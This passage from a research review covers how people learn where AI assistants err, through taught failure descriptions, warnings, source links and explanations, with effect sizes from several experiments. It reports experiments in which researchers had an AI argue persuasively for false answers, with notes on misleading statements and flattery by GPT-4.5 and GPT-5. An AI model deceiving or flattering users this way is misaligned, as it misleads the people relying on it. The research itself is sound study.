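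Real people gained less. The researchers recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty of the workers studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. For each example, they answered the question, learned the right answer and the AI's answer, and saw two related questions that called for opposite decisions about the AI. They then wrote a rule in their own words.

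In the test, participants who had received the teaching decided whether to answer each of 15 new questions themselves or leave it to the AI, without seeing the AI's answer. They scored 58.2 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for participants who had received no teaching. The comparison slightly disadvantages the taught group, because the untaught group could see the AI's answers before deciding.

Only 25 of the 50 learners wrote the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too narrow, about the form of the question, or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the examples concerned a narrower group like musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a group that studied examples chosen by a different method, 14 of 50 wrote the right rules. That group didn't see the contrasting questions, so those questions may have helped more than the choice of examples.

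Learners with the right rules scored 62.8, and the others 53.5. This doesn't prove that the rules helped, because people who write good rules may also be more careful readers. The learners with the right rules also applied them poorly. The AI got about 53% of the questions they left to it right, compared with 47% if they had chosen those questions at random, and the difference could be due to chance. Someone who followed the rules perfectly would have scored close to 100% on these questions.

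### Finding the patterns automatically

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had software write the rules, because half of the learners had written poor ones. The software looks for clusters of similar questions where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each cluster. The software then searches for counterexamples, such as questions that fit the description but lie outside the cluster, and the model revises the description.

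The counterexamples matter for the same reason that contrasting questions may have helped people. When the researchers gave the language model only captions of photographs that all contained an apple, it described them as "fruit". It wrote "apple" only when they also gave it captions from outside the group. A warning with a single example gives readers nothing to contrast it with. Adding a similar question that the assistant handles well might help them see where the problem ends.

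Teaching people these descriptions improved their accuracy by 5.2% when they looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Displaying the recommendations during the exam task without training made people less accurate.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the training had failed with GPT-3.5. One possibility was that its errors were too scattered to form a pattern. To find out, they sorted questions by existing labels, such as the exam subject or the skill that a school maths problem tests, and calculated two figures for each group:

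- coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers
- error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

High coverage means a lesson would address many of the model's errors, and a high error ratio means it wouldn't lead people to reject many correct answers. The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones.

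| Questions | Model | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, maths | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100% |
| Exam questions, health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |
| School maths problems | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| School maths problems | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

There were patterns to teach, but some were more useful than others. The 100% for exam maths means every maths subject passed the threshold, so users would just learn not to rely on GPT-3.5 for maths. With GPT-4o, a user who had learned the one lesson perfectly would still have no warning of 89% of the errors.

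The threshold would also miss many dangerous errors. If 4% of medication answers are wrong, the error ratio is 4 ÷ 96, or about 0.04, and the group wouldn't qualify. In the earlier example, though, checking a medication answer was worthwhile above a 1% chance of error, an error ratio of about 0.01. Stringham and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the stakes. But where errors are rare and serious, users can only use a failure description to decide which answers to check, not which to reject, because most of the answers it covers will be right.

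Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could rediscover these groups from the questions alone. Another AI model rated how well each generated description matched the known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Its descriptions received average ratings from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and question set. The method of Mozannar and colleagues scored between 2.4 and 3.1. For abstract algebra, it produced the description "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could apply to most of mathematics.

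These ratings measure only whether a method found the known groups. A method that also produced several false patterns would be rated just as highly, even though users who learned those patterns would be worse off.

### What people learned from the descriptions

Poor descriptions could explain why the training had failed, but Stringham and colleagues also questioned Mozannar and colleagues' measure of success, which was how many questions people got right with the AI's help. Someone can know that an AI is unreliable on a question and still get it wrong because they don't know the answer themselves. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain.

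They first tried recruiting online workers, but in a pilot study most of the answers were nonsensical or ignored the instructions. So they recruited people they knew, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Twenty people judged 20 questions, learned the descriptions from the GPT-3.5 experiment, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

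| Type of question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| General facts about the world | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that match no description | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The teaching misled people about some subjects to a degree that the average does not show. None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios, but one said that the AI did well on sociology, and participants apparently thought that this covered moral questions too. They expected the AI to fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the teaching and only 3 times afterwards. They also seem to have applied a warning about maths to statistics and machine learning, where the AI was more reliable than the warning implied.

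Some of the improvement may not reflect better knowledge of the AI at all. For questions that matched no description, the right response seems to have been "uncertain". Nobody could have known before the teaching which questions it would leave out, which explains the initial score of 0%. If five of the 20 questions were of this kind, they alone raised the average score by

5/20 × 63% ≈ 16 percentage points

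Participants with graduate-level training in computer science gained 11 points in total, and the others gained 20. Most of the gain could therefore have come from learning what the descriptions didn't cover.

The researchers also appear to have scored people on whether they applied the lessons correctly, not on whether GPT-3.5 had answered each question correctly. If so, someone who perfectly learned an inaccurate description would get full marks. This could explain why the same descriptions did well in this test but failed to improve people's answers in the earlier one. The experiment had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

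The results still show that a short lesson can change which questions people would trust an AI with, and that people interpret its wording to include related subjects. A company that warned users about "drug interactions" would have to check whether they thought this included alcohol, herbal remedies or grapefruit juice.

### Errors that users meet themselves

People could also learn where an assistant fails by using it, without being taught. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes four experiments that test this. In the first three, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. For some groups, the AI was right in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. The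 table shows how often the AI then persuaded students in the fifth conversation, where it always disagreed with them.

| Students' view on the fifth question | Learned the right answer after each conversation | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

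The AI's record mattered only when students learned the right answers. Even then, an AI that had been wrong all four times persuaded most of the students who were unsure. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so people's opinion of an AI again predicted their behavior poorly.

Students who didn't learn the answers still noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, when the AI disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. They often rejected its false claims but didn't come to doubt the AI itself. The researchers suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

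An example-based warning has an advantage here because it can include the right answer. It can also show users a pattern before they have met enough wrong answers to see it themselves. But errors met in use come from the user's own questions and occur at their natural rate, so they give a better idea of how common errors are, if the user finds out about them. None of these experiments directly compared errors that people read about with errors they met themselves.

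The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 50% of the time. After two errors in four conversations, the AI persuaded 55% of people, compared with 90% if it had made none. Human advisers persuaded 45% after two errors and 51% after none. Errors lowered the rate by about 35 percentage points for the AI but only 6 for human advisers.

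The AI's larger loss of trust resembles algorithm aversion, a term associated with a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues for cases in which people trust computers less than they rationally should. But after two errors, the AI was still about as persuasive as humans who had made none. It lost more trust mainly because people trusted it more to begin with, perhaps too much.

Researchers often suspect that early errors do particular damage, as Vicente and Matute did when they designed their tissue-sample task. The conversation experiments didn't compare early errors with late ones, so they can't confirm this. They do suggest that people most need a warning about errors at the start, when they trust an AI before having any evidence about it.

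### Lessons that are too narrow, too broad or out of date

A reader who takes an example too literally learns too little from it. After reading the warfarin story, a patient might avoid asking about ibuprofen but trust the assistant about naproxen, a similar painkiller that also raises the risk of bleeding. Some of the rules in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment were too narrow in this way. The students who kept rejecting an AI's false claims without doubting the AI similarly treated each error as a one-off. The readers of the risk cards who assumed that their own assistant would do better also generalized too little.

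The opposite mistake is to conclude from an error that the whole system is unreliable. The clearest case is the diagram-making tool described earlier, where people's bids hardly depended on whether it had failed at easy or hard tasks. A patient who reacts to the warfarin story this way will also stop trusting the assistant's recipes.

People who thought AI never made mistakes can reasonably draw some broad lessons from an example of failure. But an example doesn't show where the system is reliable, so readers have to guess. The failure descriptions in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment specified the limits of the problem, which may be why they corrected the AI's influence on people's answers about woodpeckers without reducing trust in the AI.

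Even a lesson that users understand can become false when the developer replaces the model. Stringham and colleagues found five groups of school maths problems worth warning users about for GPT-3.5, but only one for GPT-4o. At least four of the five lessons would therefore have been out of date for someone who switched to GPT-4o.

The signs that help users recognise a bad answer can also change. The first three conversation experiments used GPT-4.5, but OpenAI withdrew it before the fourth, so the researchers switched to GPT-5. On the questions used with both models, GPT-4.5 had abandoned 4.6% of the false answers it was supposed to defend, while GPT-5 abandoned none in 702 conversations. GPT-5 also flattered people much less often (in 8% of conversations, compared with 40%), but when it argued for a false answer, it made misleading statements more often (84% compared with 66%). Users who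 had learned to test answers by arguing with the AI, or to be suspicious of flattery, would have found these habits less useful with GPT-5. The fourth experiment recruited different people, which may account for part of the change.

An outdated reassurance can do more harm than an outdated warning. Suppose, as before, that a wrong medication answer costs the equivalent of 500 minutes and a check takes 5. An assistant is wrong about 8% of drug interactions and 0.5% of doses, so users learn to check the first and trust the second. Then an update reverses the two rates. Users who stick to the old lesson lose time on both kinds of question:

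- interactions: they spend 5 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 2.5, wasting 2.5 minutes per question
- doses: they accept an expected loss of 40 minutes to save 5, losing 35 minutes per question

A company that tells users what its assistant is good at therefore has even more reason to keep the information current than one that lists only its weaknesses. Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning the tests for each new model and sending users updated descriptions when the model is released. That assumes people can unlearn an old lesson as easily as they learned it, which none of these experiments tested.

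## Warnings paired with a way to check the answer

A patient warned that an assistant often gets drug interactions wrong still needs a way to find out whether ibuprofen is safe. If the warfarin story changes behaviour more than a percentage does, this could be because it directs readers to a pharmacist, and the concrete details might add nothing.

### Threat and efficacy

The Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, describes how people respond to frightening messages. They first judge how serious the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they then judge whether the recommended action would prevent the harm (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who are confident of both act to reduce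 the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message exaggerates.

A warning for the patient on warfarin could cover all four:

- **Severity:** "The user was in hospital with a bleeding stomach."
- **Susceptibility:** "4% of this assistant's answers about medication are wrong."
- **Response efficacy:** "A pharmacist can tell you whether two medicines are safe together."
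- **Self-efficacy:** "Call the number on your pill bottle. It takes five minutes."

Perceived risk covers only severity and susceptibility. Efficacy matters for the checking rule too, because a check is worthwhile only if it catches errors and takes little enough effort. The model could also explain why people who read Zhou and colleagues' risk cards trusted AI less but felt no surer about when to use it, since the cards described threats but not how to deal with them.

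### How much efficacy information adds

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the meta-analysis that Zhou and colleagues cite, covers 127 papers, with 248 samples and 27,372 people. The experiments compared a frightening message, on a subject such as smoking or vaccination, with a milder message, a neutral one or none. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by d = 0.29. The effect was d = 0.43 for messages that included an efficacy statement.

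Messages without such a statement had weaker effects but didn't backfire, contrary to a strong version of the theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages worked better when they recommended a one-time action than a repeated one. That is discouraging for AI warnings, because users have to decide whether to check each new answer.

Most of the evidence on efficacy comes from comparing different experiments, which also varied in subject and audience. Experiments that tested the same threat with and without efficacy information have had conflicting results. In Wong and Cappella's experiment, the frightening message had no effect when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In Wurtele and Maddux's, the frightening message had its largest effect (1.42) without any efficacy information, though each of those comparisons involved only 40 people.

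Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated self-efficacy from response efficacy. They analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes.

| Information in the frightening message | Effect with it (d) | Effect without it (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| The reader is able to do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

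Telling people that an action works seems to help, while telling them that they can do it (self-efficacy information) seems to add nothing. But only one of the experiments varied this information independently, so it may be too early to dismiss it.

ChatGPT's warning "Check important info" contains no response-efficacy information as Bigsby and Albarracín define it, because it recommends an action without linking it to a good outcome. The sentence "A pharmacist can tell you whether two medicines are safe together" makes that link without a number or example.

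These results make the rival explanation plausible. An experiment might compare an example that ends with effective advice to a percentage given without advice. If the advice adds as much as it does in the table, the example would have an advantage of about 0.17 even if concreteness had no effect.

Examples might still be needed to make people care about the advice. *Threatening communication*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Each had an effect only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat and 0.71 for efficacy). If this is right, a patient who thinks ibuprofen is harmless won't call a pharmacist, even if the call would be easy and useful, until something like the warfarin story changes their mind. But only six experiments met the criteria, and the larger meta-analysis found that frightening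 messages had some effect without efficacy statements. That analysis included attitudes and intentions, which may be easier to change than behaviour.

### A safety bundle for older users

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested an AI warning that recommends a check but includes no error rate or example. They recruited 200 people aged 60 or over in mainland China through community centres, clinic waiting areas and WeChat groups.

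Everyone looked at screenshots of two AI conversations, one about a travel or service decision and the other about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. For a randomly chosen half, the screenshots also included a "safety bundle" below each answer:

- two or three source labels, such as "authoritative source A", which didn't refer to real sources
- a note that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the user, with advice to check authoritative sources and consult professionals when appropriate

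| Outcome | Without the bundle | With the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Trust-calibration index | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% |

The bundle raised people's intention to verify by a medium amount (d = 0.50) and slightly lowered perceived trustworthiness. Their intention to rely on the answer didn't change significantly. People may have planned to use the answer after checking it, which would be a sensible response.

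However, the questions about verification closely followed the wording of the warning. The bundle advised people to check authoritative sources and consult professionals, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would cross-check the information, preferred authoritative sources, and would consult professionals or experienced people. Someone who had just read the advice could easily tell which answers the researchers hoped for.

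The trust-calibration index sounds like a measure of appropriate reliance, but it is simply a person's intention to rely minus their intention to verify, after putting both on a common scale. Dividing each difference between the groups by the overall standard deviation shows where the change came from:

(−0.06 ÷ 0.56) − (0.31 ÷ 0.63) ≈ −0.11 − 0.49 = −0.60

This is close to the reported change of −0.58. About four-fifths of that change comes from counting the increase in verification intention a second time. The index also doesn't depend on whether the answers were right. Yu and colleagues wrote cautious answers with no false information, yet a person who distrusted all of them would have got an excellent score.

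The researchers also measured behaviour by placing an expandable item labelled "source information" below the questions. More people opened it in the bundle group, but after adjustment for differences such as education, the odds ratio was 1.76 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 3.27), which is compatible with no difference between the groups. The adjustment mattered because 30% of the bundle group had been to college, compared with 14% of the other group. The item contained only a brief, neutral panel, so opening it indicates at most curiosity about sources. The bundle had also mentioned that source information could be expanded, which may have made people more likely to notice the item.

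A third of the participants had help from a relative or an interviewer, who could read the screen aloud. Among the 134 who managed alone, the bundle raised verification intention by only 0.20, and the adjusted effect wasn't significant (p = 0.08). The published averages imply an increase of about 0.5 among those with help. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, but a warning read aloud is probably harder to ignore than one on a screen. Interviewers could also see which version they were reading and may have influenced the answers.

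Everyone saw either the whole bundle or none of it, so the experiment can't show whether the labels, the admission of uncertainty or the advice to check made the difference. Yu and colleagues suggest testing every combination of the three parts. That makes eight versions, but it doesn't require eight times as many people. If 200 people were divided equally among the versions, 100 would see each part and 100 wouldn't. One part probably has a smaller effect than the bundle, though, so a good test would still need a larger sample.

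### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), some with three links to real sources, some with both, and some with neither. Participants could open the links but not search the internet.

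| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With nothing added, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers seemed more plausible.

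Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The rise wasn't significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002). General disclaimers tend to make users reject good advice along with bad, but sources apparently didn't.

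Sources alone were best when Theta was wrong, but that doesn't make them the best choice for an accurate assistant. Let a be the share of answers that are right. If people react as they did in the experiment, sources with an explanation lead to more correct decisions than sources alone when

a × (79.9 − 73.4) > (1 − a) × (76.9 − 68.2)

which is true when a is above about 57%. For an assistant that is right 96% of the time, the explanation is worth including unless its rare errors do far more harm than rejecting a good answer.

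Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where links were available. That figure was 64% in an earlier study by the same team, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher. People probably check more when someone is watching, which is another reason to be careful with their questionnaire answers.

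When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of this modest difference may be due to the kind of person who checks sources rather than to the checking itself. People also spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with about one minute when they didn't.

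Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though they agreed with Theta less often. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages. Invented or irrelevant links might increase confidence without helping anyone find an error, and labels like "authoritative source A" could do the same.

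Some explanations contained a contradiction that revealed the error. One of Theta's responses stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and only three of the 12 false explanations contained one, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Still, a contradiction is more useful than a notice under every answer because it appears in a particular faulty answer.

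Kim and colleagues measured the effect of giving people a way to check the answer without a warning. They didn't test whether a frightening example would have persuaded more people to open the links. Links also help only if they cover the right question, since a patient who doesn't mention warfarin may get accurate pages that don't mention it either.

### Warnings beside a human-like assistant

The assistant's design can also counteract a warning. In the experiment by Reani and colleagues described earlier, the AI financial adviser had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a bot number, and wrote in a friendly or machine-like style. The detailed results only partly support the conclusion that a human-like adviser lowers perceived risk by raising trust.

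People who found the adviser more human-like had more confidence in its competence, and those with more confidence thought its advice less risky. This pattern was strongest among people who knew little about finance. Emotional trust didn't lower perceived risk, and in some analyses it went with slightly higher perceived risk. Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like thought its advice slightly *more* risky, mainly because of those who knew more about finance.

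These are correlations between questionnaire answers from a single session, and Reani and colleagues say that they don't establish cause and effect. The researchers did assign the designs at random, but the designs had no significant effect on either kind of trust. The fully human-like version scored only 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one on a seven-point scale of human-likeness. Among people with little financial knowledge, each of those points went with a fall in perceived risk of 0.093 through confidence in the adviser's competence. Even if the whole relationship were causal, the change of design would lower their perceived risk through this route by only

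0.57 × 0.093 ≈ 0.05 points out of 7

A warning shown with such a design might therefore have only a small effect to counteract. That effect could be larger for an assistant people talk to every day, or for medical advice, but none of these studies tested a warning with human-like and machine-like versions of the same assistant.

If there is a conflict, it would matter most for novices, who have the least knowledge to judge the advice. Reani and colleagues suggest using friendly language only alongside evidence of competence, such as the data behind a recommendation and how uncertain it is. They also propose a brief line on the consequences of being wrong. For the patient, that could be "Taking these together can cause serious bleeding", followed by advice to call a pharmacist.

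It helps if the warning names someone to check with, such as a pharmacist, because a user who reads only "check this answer" may ask the assistant whether it is sure, especially if the assistant seems like a person. In their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues had people repeat their tasks using follow-up prompts that asked ChatGPT, for example, to explain its answer step by step, give sources or try again. In 47 repeated tasks, people corrected three wrong answers and left at least seven uncorrected, but their confidence rose in 19 of the tasks.
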